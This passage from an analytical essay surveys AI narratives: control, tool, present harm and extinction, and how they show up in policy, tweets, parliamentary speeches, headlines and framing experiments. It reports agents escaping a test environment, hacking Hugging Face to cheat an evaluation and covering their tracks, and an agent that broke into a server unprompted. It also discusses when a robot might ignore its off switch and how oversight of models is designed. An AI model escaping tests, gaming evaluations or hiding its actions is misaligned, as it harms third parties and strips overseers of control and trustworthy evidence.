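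His example is a robot, Robbie, that is booking a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie books without asking, the average result is +10. If it proposes the booking first and lets Harriet switch it off, she will do so in the 40% of cases where the booking would be worse for her than nothing, which gives 0. In the other 60% the average is +30, so proposing first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. Robbie therefore does better by letting Harriet switch it off. More generally, if U is the value of the action to the human, a robot that defers expects E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best it can expect by deciding alone.

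This result depends on two assumptions. Harriet has to know what is good for her, because a robot that expects her to press the switch by mistake may do better by ignoring her. Robbie also has to remain unsure of U, because once it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring. MIRI's researchers have objected that a very capable machine might learn all it can about human wishes and then stop deferring. In any case, companies do not build today's language models on Russell's design.

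### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft took a more direct approach on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main clauses. A model may never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, and the model may not go past it without new permission. Text that a model finds on a web page or receives from another AI has no authority over it, which protects against attackers who plant instructions there. If a model can finish a task only by seriously breaking the code, it must fail the task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that the same limits apply to any AI to which the model delegates work.

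Much of the press coverage was prompted by an incident in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a security evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the incident "a warning shot" in a Reuters interview. The Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), put the number of agents at roughly 700 and reported that they had at times tried to cover their tracks. At the systemic layer, this was the problem Wiener described, in which a machine goes to dangerous lengths to do what its makers asked. But the incident can't have given Microsoft the idea for the code, because work on it had begun five or six months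 before publication.

Microsoft states its worldview explicitly. It writes that "people matter more than AI" and that its AI is "not conscious", and it rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. The developer Reece (2026) welcomed the draft because it rules out treating AI as a future equal of humanity. In the constitution for its Claude models, by contrast, Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can have moral status. This matters for policy because if AI systems have no interests, nobody has to weigh them. Anyone less sure than Microsoft would want at least some research before giving humans an unlimited right to correct and shut down AI systems.

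The code has attracted attention, but Microsoft has not yet put it into practice. Hennis reports that Microsoft calls it a north star, is not yet using it to train models, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

### The golem and the sorcerer's apprentice

Wiener named his last book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) after the golem of Jewish legend, a man of clay whom a rabbi shapes and brings to life with a holy word. In the best-known version, Rabbi Loew of Prague makes the golem to protect the Jewish community from its persecutors. It obeys literally and has no judgement of its own. In some tellings, the word on its forehead is *emet*, truth, and the rabbi can stop it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met*, dead. This works as an off switch, but in an older Polish version the golem has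 grown so tall that when the rabbi rubs out the letter, the clay falls on him and kills him.

Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), which Wiener also used, is about someone who can start a machine but not stop it. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the word that ends the spell. He splits it with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water. Then the sorcerer comes home and puts everything right.

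These stories fit the control narrative better than Frankenstein does. The golem does useful work, and the broom causes trouble only because the apprentice lacks the word to stop it. Readers come away thinking that people may use such powers if they are skilled enough and have prepared a way to stop. Goethe's poem, though, has a master who already knows the spell. MIRI thinks the equivalent expertise is missing for superintelligence, which no engineer has yet managed.

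### Why safety advocates and companies both like it

Russell signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Microsoft has a team for building superintelligence, and dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes the team's goal as systems that are subordinate, controllable and designed to serve human interests. Russell, Microsoft and the Chinese officials who call for "controllable" technology could all endorse the statement that humans must stay in control of AI.

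They can agree because the sentence does not specify who has to prove what, or when. Russell reads it as a condition that developers must meet before going further. A company can read it as a description of the product it is developing, and business customers will pay for a system that stops when told. Amadori and colleagues give an example of confidence that developers will manage it, quoting OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI said then that it was optimistic, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

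The company version has some substance. Gibson reports that the draft code puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence, and Microsoft would have to give something up to follow it. The rule that a model must fail rather than break the code will also annoy customers. Suleyman told Reuters that the laboratories should now coordinate, which is more than a company needs to say to sell software.

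### Who controls, and whether to build

The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control. Microsoft's draft ranks the company's code first, the policies of businesses that deploy the model second, and users' preferences third. People who are affected by the model but don't use it, such as a job applicant whose CV it sorts, have no place in the order. Hennis notes that the hierarchy leaves legal duties unchanged, so the applicant still has whatever rights the law gives her. In an earlier policy paper, Microsoft itself wrote that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone".

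Better control can make this problem worse. A government that wants to do something cruel usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them refuse. An AI that never resists its authorised operator would remove that obstacle. Amadori and colleagues make the related point that a country that wins the AI race might not remain stable internally. Rules about shutdown don't help when the AI is doing what its operator wants.

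The other neglected question is whether to build powerful AI at all. Microsoft forecasts that AI will surpass human performance in most tasks within a decade. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes the company's view that "containing, controlling, and aligning such a powerful force" is among humanity's greatest challenges. Calling this a challenge implies that someone will take it up. Microsoft's draft opens with the premise that technology exists to advance human civilisation, which resembles Andreessen's position. The decision to build therefore comes from the progress narrative, while the control narrative covers how to build safely.

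Wiener himself asked both questions. In 1947 he publicly refused to give an aircraft company a copy of his wartime research, because it would help build guided missiles. Two years later he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories would put its members out of work. He suggested that the union might help make the machines, so that the profits went to labour, or might want to suppress them completely. The idea of control leaves room for both ownership and refusal, so if Microsoft's version omits them, the most likely explanation is that Microsoft wrote it.

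### AI as normal technology

The most developed statement of the tool narrative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI like a separate species, as they think both utopians and doomsayers do.

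A typical item in Narayanan and Kapoor's litany is a tool that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. At the systemic layer, they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people have to retrain, firms have to reorganise, and regulators in areas such as medicine demand proof. Their worldview is that institutions matter more than inventions, and that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do as well as on how capable it is.

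Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI to electricity, as Andrew Ng does, but they draw a different conclusion from the comparison. Ng takes it to mean that everybody will benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow, awkward change, pointing out that factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around electricity.

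Writers in this camp also explain where their opponents' myths come from. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, when the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "Singularity" after which machines would either wipe humans out or serve them as if they were gods. This may well be where many people in Silicon Valley got the idea, but it can't be the whole history, since Wiener was already worrying about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960.

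By late 2026, AI had improved much faster than most people expected, and the argument had shifted in response. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. Their chart has two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI company heads score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, a position Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. Another camp treats institutions as fixed and tries to slow the technology, according to the consultant Neely's (2026) summary in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. Kapoor and colleagues would take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously and redesign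 the institutions. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would look for a better way to run trials.

Narayanan has given a condition under which this view would fail. His conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in July, defends the framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. MIRI expects such a discontinuity, so the two sides disagree about a future event, and in principle one of them will turn out to be wrong. This answers a critic who might suspect that no evidence could count against the view, because any delay in AI's effects confirms it and any leap in ability is irrelevant to it.

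### Products, liability and resilience

If AI counts as an instrument, existing legal categories can cover it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

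The alternative is to hold the machine responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use this status to escape their own duties. The Commission did not take up the idea. *Human like or a tool?* (Reed, 2025) outlines a plan to compare "human-like" and "tool" metaphors in European and American AI legislation and study their link to liability, but reports no findings yet.

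In the tool narrative, a ban on development looks misplaced because the danger lies in how AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a persuasive email, which might be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. The model that writes it can't always distinguish the two, but the email provider and the bank can add their own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It includes better cybersecurity, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and treat alignment, the work of giving AI the right goals, as only one part of a larger portfolio.

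Narayanan and Kapoor discuss strict limits on who may develop powerful AI, but argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, where one failure could affect everybody. Their narrative did not keep them from considering drastic restrictions, but it led them to give the drawbacks more weight. Someone who thinks the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover would readily accept the same drawbacks.

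### An instrument of the powerful

The present-harm account is a second version of the tool narrative. Its supporters agree that AI is a human instrument, but they ask who holds it and whom it is already hurting.

Discussions of AI's harms routinely cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A supporter of the normal-technology view would see a defective product, and the companies did improve their software. Many critics went further, arguing that the fault might lie in the purpose as well as the error rate, because a more accurate program also makes it easier for the police to track people. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. In this version of the story,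 bans are clearly an option, at least for particular uses.

Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, after Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. DAIR wants communities to lead research. In one project, its research fellow Raesetje Sefala and colleagues used satellite images and machine learning to study segregation in South Africa. The official census put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, which made the gap between them hard to track. The work shows that DAIR doesn't object to AI as such, since the researchers used it to help people overlooked in official statistics.

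At the systemic layer, people who hold this account point to low-paid workers who label data, to surveillance, and to the few companies that own the computers. Their worldview is that technology serves whoever pays for it unless others have the power to object. A fitting myth is the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine that toured Europe and beat famous opponents with a human player hidden inside. The critics likewise tell their readers to look for the people behind AI systems.

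Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader attack in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They coined the term TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they say inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and they argue that both the promise of utopia and the warning of extinction help to justify the race. Their paper also makes an engineering argument:

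1. Engineers test a system against a specification, which states what it is for and the conditions it must withstand.
2. AGI is supposed to do everything, anywhere, so it has no such specification.
3. Nobody can therefore show that it is safe.
4. Developers should give up on AGI and build well-defined systems for particular tasks.

Some of those they criticise have replied. In 2023, the transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the thesis to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored the movement's left-wing tradition. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruism movement, objected in *Asterisk* magazine that the acronym lumps together people who disagree, including about whether AI should speed up or slow down. This objection is strong, because the acronym would cover both Andreessen and MIRI, who want opposite policies. The history of an idea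 also can't show whether it is true, which was the problem with calling MIRI apocalyptic.

The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history. Its weak point is the third step, because people do manage the risks of general-purpose things, such as computers and electricity, by testing parts and particular uses. Developers also now test models for specific dangerous abilities. But no list of tests covers everything a very general system might do.

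Gebru and Torres reject MIRI's fears, but like MIRI, they want companies to stop trying to build AGI. So a halt need not look absurd to people who hold a tool narrative, if they think AGI is a bad tool.

### Tools that act for themselves

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, states the tool narrative in its strictest form. He argues that AI systems have no agency, because their goals come from outside and any variety in their answers comes from randomness that developers built in. He also argues that they can't lie, because lying requires a motive and an idea of what the other person believes. In his view, talk of machines that "decide" only diverts attention from the companies and authorities that use them. He wrote that every existing system, including language models, was useful only within the domain its makers designed it for.

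Recent events have weakened that last claim, and the others look less secure than they did. Models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In the July incident, OpenAI supplied the test, but the models found their own way to a good score, by going through another company's servers. *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, a November blog post (Neely, 2026), describes an attack that Google had just reported, in which an agent read security patches, built working exploits and broke into a server with no human directing it. Philosophers can still dispute whether a model that hides its actions is deceiving anyone in Rehak's sense, but an investigator has to deal with the misleading evidence either way.

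Rehak's conclusion about responsibility is stronger than his description. The law has long made owners pay for damage by their animals and employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work, even though animals and employees act by themselves. A legislator could accept that AI agents choose their own methods and still make the company that deployed them pay for the damage they cause.

But some policies that go with the tool narrative do get weaker. A defect is harder to prove in a system that no one designed to behave in a particular way. Compensation comes after the harm, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Product rules also depend on a product staying the same after it is tested, whereas an agent may encounter new instructions, new software and other agents within a day.

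### From tool to insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to this problem with a different comparison. In the essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026), he proposes that companies treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders (people with access to important systems). A careful firm limits what each insider can do because any capable insider can make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence. He doesn't assume that models are malicious.

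He begins by noting that engineers could trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can yet do that with a large model. Using a second model to watch the first leaves a company with what he calls "nested black boxes". He therefore wants the controls outside the model, following a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He insists that models show their reasoning, but he wouldn't rely on it, because what a model writes may not reflect what it is doing.

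The table compares the policies that follow from thinking of AI as a product with those in Nadella's essay.

| Question | AI as a product | AI as an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Likely trouble | A defect or a careless user | A mistake or a compromise, at any time |
| Time for checks | Mainly before sale | Continuously, including during attacks and failures |
| Main limit | Design and instructions | Permissions that the deploying company sets outside the model |
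| Evidence | Test results | Tamper-proof records of every meaningful action |
| After a failure | Recall and compensation | Shutdown in mid-task, then disclosure of which controls failed |

Much stays the same under the new comparison. Nadella still insists that companies cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf, which is the core of the tool narrative. He also sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", and none of his seven principles involves a regulator. The independent validation he asks for is independent of the model, not of the company. Comparing models to staff makes this internal oversight seem natural, because employers normally discipline their own staff. If he had compared models to dangerous pathogens, readers might have expected government licences and inspections.

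He also does not suggest using fewer models. Neely, who likes the comparison, writes that it is not a reason to slow adoption, and that companies should adopt AI "the way a bank hires". But banks also turn applicants down, and an employee has reasons to behave well that a model may lack, such as a salary, a reputation and a fear of prison. No employee can work as 700 copies at once. A reader who took the comparison further than Nadella does might conclude that companies should not use some models at all.

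Other explanations for the new policy are at least as good as the new metaphor. The incidents of that summer could have led Nadella to both the metaphor and the policy. Microsoft also sells software for managing identities, permissions and security records, so it would benefit if every customer treated AI as an insider. And part of the policy came before the metaphor, because in its September draft, where AI is a subordinate, Microsoft already expected models with access to a computer system to have only the minimum privileges.

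## How often each narrative appears in policy papers, politicians' posts and the press

A close reading of a text by Andreessen or MIRI shows how a narrative works in that text. To measure how often politicians and journalists repeat the narrative, researchers collect hundreds or even millions of texts and sort them with keyword lists, human readers or, increasingly, language models.

Counting shows how common a narrative is and when it became common, but not who believes it. A senator who posts about beating China may believe the race argument, or may use it because it wins over colleagues. Keyword lists also catch explicit terms such as "bias" or "China" but miss the story of Prometheus unless someone names him, so coders seldom measure the myth layer. Most studies have no separate category for the apocalypse narrative, so its spread is hard to document.

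### Who leads whom on Twitter

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether the American public influences what Congress says about AI. He searched for keywords from three frames in 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. The innovation frame, about growth and industry, is close to the progress narrative, and the competition frame is the race argument. The ethics frame covers bias, rights, accountability and safety, so it mixes the present-harm account with parts of the control narrative.

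| Share of AI messages with each frame | Public tweets | Congress tweets | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper figures look high partly because a single keyword is enough for a text to count, and a long article is much more likely to contain one than a tweet is. The averages for Congress don't show how quickly its AI tweets changed. In three years, the share using the ethics narrative rose from almost none to about half, and the share using the competition narrative rose from almost none to about a quarter.

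It is hard to tell whether Congress follows the public or the reverse, because two trends that both rise will correlate even if they are unrelated. Schiff first used an ARIMA model to account for how each week's tweets depend on earlier weeks, then checked whether Congress tweeted more than expected in the weeks when the public did. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing, Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets than its weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. When congressional tweets rose by one standard deviation, public tweets increased by only 2.4%.

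Schiff takes this gap as a sign that the public leads. But a match within the same week doesn't show who moved first, and the two results have about the same statistical significance. Congress also posts only a handful of tweets a week, so its count varies more in percentage terms than the public's 31,000, which could produce much of the gap.

His second method, vector autoregression, is more informative because it uses the order of events. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

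C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N are the weekly numbers of messages from Congress, the public and the *New York Times*, and t is the week. If p₁ and p₂ are zero, the public's tweets from the past two weeks don't help predict what Congress will tweet next. Schiff found that they do help. Public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention, while Congress had no such influence on the public. Schiff acknowledges that this doesn't prove causation. A new product might lead the public to tweet about it first and a senator to do so a week later, even if the senator read none of the public's tweets.

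When he repeated the analysis for each frame, the public led Congress only on innovation. In the same-week results, a typical rise in public tweets went with 20% more congressional tweets about innovation, 13% more about ethics and 4% more about competition, but only the innovation figure was statistically significant. All of Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest influence on ethics. The usual summary, that the public influences policymakers only when it talks about economics, is therefore a little too strong.

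The public's use of the ethics frame grew only from 5–6% to 8%, so it probably didn't cause the surge in Congress. Legislators may have adopted the frame from campaigners, experts or each other. Schiff suggests legislators may listen only to messages they already like, or that people who tweet about AI care more about innovation than ethics.

Those people are not representative of Americans, and Twitter also differs from other media. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which used software to identify recurring AI frames, found relatively more coverage of devices such as smart-home gadgets in the news and relatively more discussion of issues such as European law on Twitter. Tweeting about a topic also takes a legislator less effort than any other way of giving it attention. Researchers need to run experiments on legislators to find out whether a frame changes what they do, and some have done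 so.

### Parliaments since ChatGPT

Schiff's data end three years before the release of ChatGPT. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers a later period, using 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70%. Among those, the share about work rose from 18% to 34%, but speeches about AI and work were still well under 1% of all speeches.

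Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to label each speech about AI and work in its original language, without giving it the speaker's party. The labels covered whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and what the speaker wanted done. The model's output agreed well with a human coder's, with 98% accuracy on whether a speech was relevant and a score of almost 0.9 out of 1 on the threat and remedy labels.

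Of the politicians' proposals, 55% were for investment and faster adoption, 22% for regulation or restriction, and 21% for training. Only 2% were for compensating workers who lose out, a category that includes universal basic income.

Parties differed more in what they said about the subject than in how often they raised it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis called AI a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers mentioned opportunity in 80–86% of theirs. The radical right's emphasis on opportunity is surprising, because workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think radical-right parties fit AI into the language they already use about national strength and the danger of falling behind.

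The study also tests part of the chain from story to policy. Speakers who described AI as a threat mostly wanted regulation, and those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. Even social democrats, who were divided over whether AI was a threat or an opportunity, followed this pattern. The stories and remedies therefore go together, as Inayatullah's method suggests they should. But both labels come from the same speech, and a politician who already wants to regulate will naturally begin with the threat. Governing parties also spoke more of opportunity than opposition parties did, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. This suggests that being in government or opposition also affects which story a speaker tells.

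Chueri and Törnberg coded only speech about work, so a speech about extinction would not count unless it also mentioned jobs. They also put moratoria and bans in the same category as workplace safeguards and taxes on robots, so the 22% doesn't separate legislators who proposed slowing AI down from those who wanted employers to consult their staff.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers much less material, 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six US Senate oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024. It also examines who was missing from the witness list. This is useful because senators choose the witnesses, so how often a narrative appears in testimony depends partly on whom they invited.

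### Government strategies and replies to the AI Act

A national strategy lasts longer than a speech and commits a government to a position and often to a budget. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, most from 2017 to 2020. They interpreted the texts rather than counting words, but looked for the same elements in every country's documents.

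All four governments told much the same story. They described AI as a historic break, or as the latest in a line of great inventions, and said it was coming whatever anyone did. They said international competition made it a necessity, and a German strategy paper warned that "the fast beat the slow". They also said the future was uncertain, so the country needed leadership, which they offered to provide. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this offer is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is inevitable, since leaders can't do much to shape something that is bound to happen.

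The plans that followed differed greatly. Germany emphasised manufacturing and the values of its constitution, while France wanted to use AI for medicine and cleaner transport. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for industry, and China planned to monitor and predict social problems to keep order. The shared story might explain why none of the four considered doing without AI, but the sample was unlikely to include a counterexample, because a government that had decided against AI would be unlikely to publish a strategy for it.

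Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such strategies help create the future they describe. Governments fund the vision, firms and researchers organise around the funding, and politicians then have to deliver what they promised. Bareis and Katzenbach call this "lock-in". A narrative could plausibly limit later choices this way, because changing course becomes difficult even for people who no longer believe it. But most of the documents they studied come from the beginning of this process, so they can't show whether lock-in happened.

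Governments agreed with each other more than the people they consulted agreed among themselves. *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law* (Bakiner, 2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act. According to the summary in *The Stories We Govern By*, respondents disagreed about what AI is, how far law can or should guide technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. Interest groups framed their concerns differently, and respondents also disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

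In Brussels, at least, several narratives reached the people writing the law, who may not have taken them all seriously. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) conclude in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that EU policy from 2019 to 2025 repeats Silicon Valley's faith in technical fixes. They see a tension between the binding AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. If they are right, one narrative dominated the result despite the variety Bakiner found among respondents. Someone would have to trace which submissions changed the text to show that they made a difference.

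### Danger in the headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The largest group, 37%, warned of "impending danger". Another 26% explained what AI products were or did, and 13% described something useful that AI could do.

The danger group includes a headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk as well as one about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", so the 37% covers more than the apocalypse narrative. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so that statement can't explain the earlier warnings. They found no clear difference between left-wing and right-wing newspapers. A 2018 British study had found that right-leaning newspapers wrote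 more about economics and security and left-leaning ones more about ethics and discrimination.

Headlines exaggerate, so studies of whole articles are a useful check. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software that recognises the type of situation, or "frame", that a word evokes, such as a person being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it. Vague references to danger grew most, with journalists writing more often of "AI risks" without saying what the risk was or who might suffer from it. Readers and politicians can attach any narrative to a phrase like that.

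More news coverage of AI's dangers doesn't necessarily mean more panic. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found their coverage more nuanced and critical than previous accounts assumed. Roe and Perkins suggest alarming headlines could lead the public to see AI as a threat that needs urgent regulation, but they did not measure public opinion and recommend comparing headlines with polls.

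### Did extinction risk crowd out present harms?

As warnings of extinction spread in 2023, several critics said the warnings were drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed errors in face-analysis software, said that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Others replied that people can worry about both, but neither side offered much evidence.

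Late that year, an AI governance analyst closer to the extinction-risk side looked for indicators. The table lists the five and the main problem with each.

| Indicator | What happened in 2023 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss | At Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four sessions on risks concerned extreme ones |
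| Google searches | Interest in most present harms and their critics held steady or rose | A search is not a policy decision |
| Twitter followers | Prominent critics gained followers faster than before | People may have come to watch the argument |
| Grants | The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021 | Foundations plan their grants months ahead |
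| Environmental politics | Rich countries had reduced air pollution before they took up climate change | AI campaigners disagree more about which harms are real |

The analyst also used the search data to estimate how interest in extinction risk affects interest in present harms, assuming that general interest in AI drives both and that other influences on them are unrelated. For ten of the 14 topics, the result was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. When searches about extinction risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, also rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell, the latter only slightly. The analyst says other factors could have distorted these estimates. The analyst considers each of the five indicators weak on its own, but thinks that together they give some reason to doubt that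 extinction risk had reduced attention to present harms.

The doubt is reasonable, but the indicators mostly measure totals, while the critics were complaining about shares. Interest in all AI topics grew sharply in 2023, so present harms could have gained followers and money that year and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. A few months is also too short for foundations or legislatures to change their priorities much. Parliamentary speech would provide a better test if someone coded it for both kinds of risk, because debating time is limited and time spent on one subject leaves less for others. Experimenters have tested the distraction claim on individual readers.

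The analyst came to see the argument about distraction as a distraction itself, and was too hopeful in thinking that agreement on the size of the risks would end it. Two legislators could agree that both dangers are serious and still have to decide which one gets the next hearing.

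## Randomised experiments with stories of progress, present harm and extinction

Randomised experiments can show whether a story changes people's minds, which counting texts can't do because people who already worry about AI are more likely to seek out and repeat worrying stories. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to read different stories or none. With enough volunteers, the groups start with nearly the same mix of ages, politics and earlier opinions. If their answers then differ by more than chance would normally produce, the story caused the difference.

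A survey at a Harvard book talk had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from other effects of the event. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% over the event. But people who attend a talk on this subject are unusually interested in it, and some may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

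In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used random groups to test whether describing AI in human terms changed readers' views, and found little or no difference. They measured the effect of frightening articles without random groups, by comparing the same people's answers before and after reading. After 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks and other serious harms, they thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, which could explain part of the drop in confidence. It remained unclear whether the readers became more worried about losing control of AI.

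### Pandora's box in one sentence

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of a frame from the myth layer, with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read a "social progress" frame, which said that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

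Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about the ban, so that higher numbers meant more support for AI, and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.41 after the Pandora sentence, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The gap between progress and Pandora was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But neither group differed clearly from the people who read neither sentence, so the experiment can't show whether the progress sentence raised support, the Pandora sentence lowered it, or both.

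Bingaman and colleagues also assigned pictures at random. Some people saw an Amazon speaker and Apple's Siri logo, some saw personal robots, and others saw villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they affected support in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about progress and saw the speaker and Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read about Pandora's dangers and saw the film villains.

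"Pandora's box" is the researchers' label for a sentence about danger that didn't mention a jar or a box. The film villains are closer to what Inayatullah means by myth, since they bring a familiar story to mind without retelling it. They had an effect only alongside a matching claim, which fits his method. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in support. The half-point gap compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, which makes the influence of pictures look larger than it typically was. The ban was only one part of the score, so the result doesn't show whether anyone became more willing to ban AI.

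### From belief to policy

A single sentence is a weak treatment compared with the articles people usually read. A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* tested mock news articles of about 400 words on roughly 3,000 Americans. One article described the prospect of more accurate diagnoses, safer streets and lessons that suit each pupil. The other covered the same subjects but described the risks, mainly harms to everyday life, such as the possibility that students would no longer learn to write.

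Longer texts had larger effects. On a seven-point scale, the risk article made people's expectations of AI's impact 0.80 points more negative, and the benefit article made them 0.40 points more positive. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the risk article and rose by 0.24 after the benefit article. Opinions about government changed less. The risk article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not lower it. Readers of the risk article also agreed more, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is a very demanding condition and the kind of precaution Andreessen opposes.

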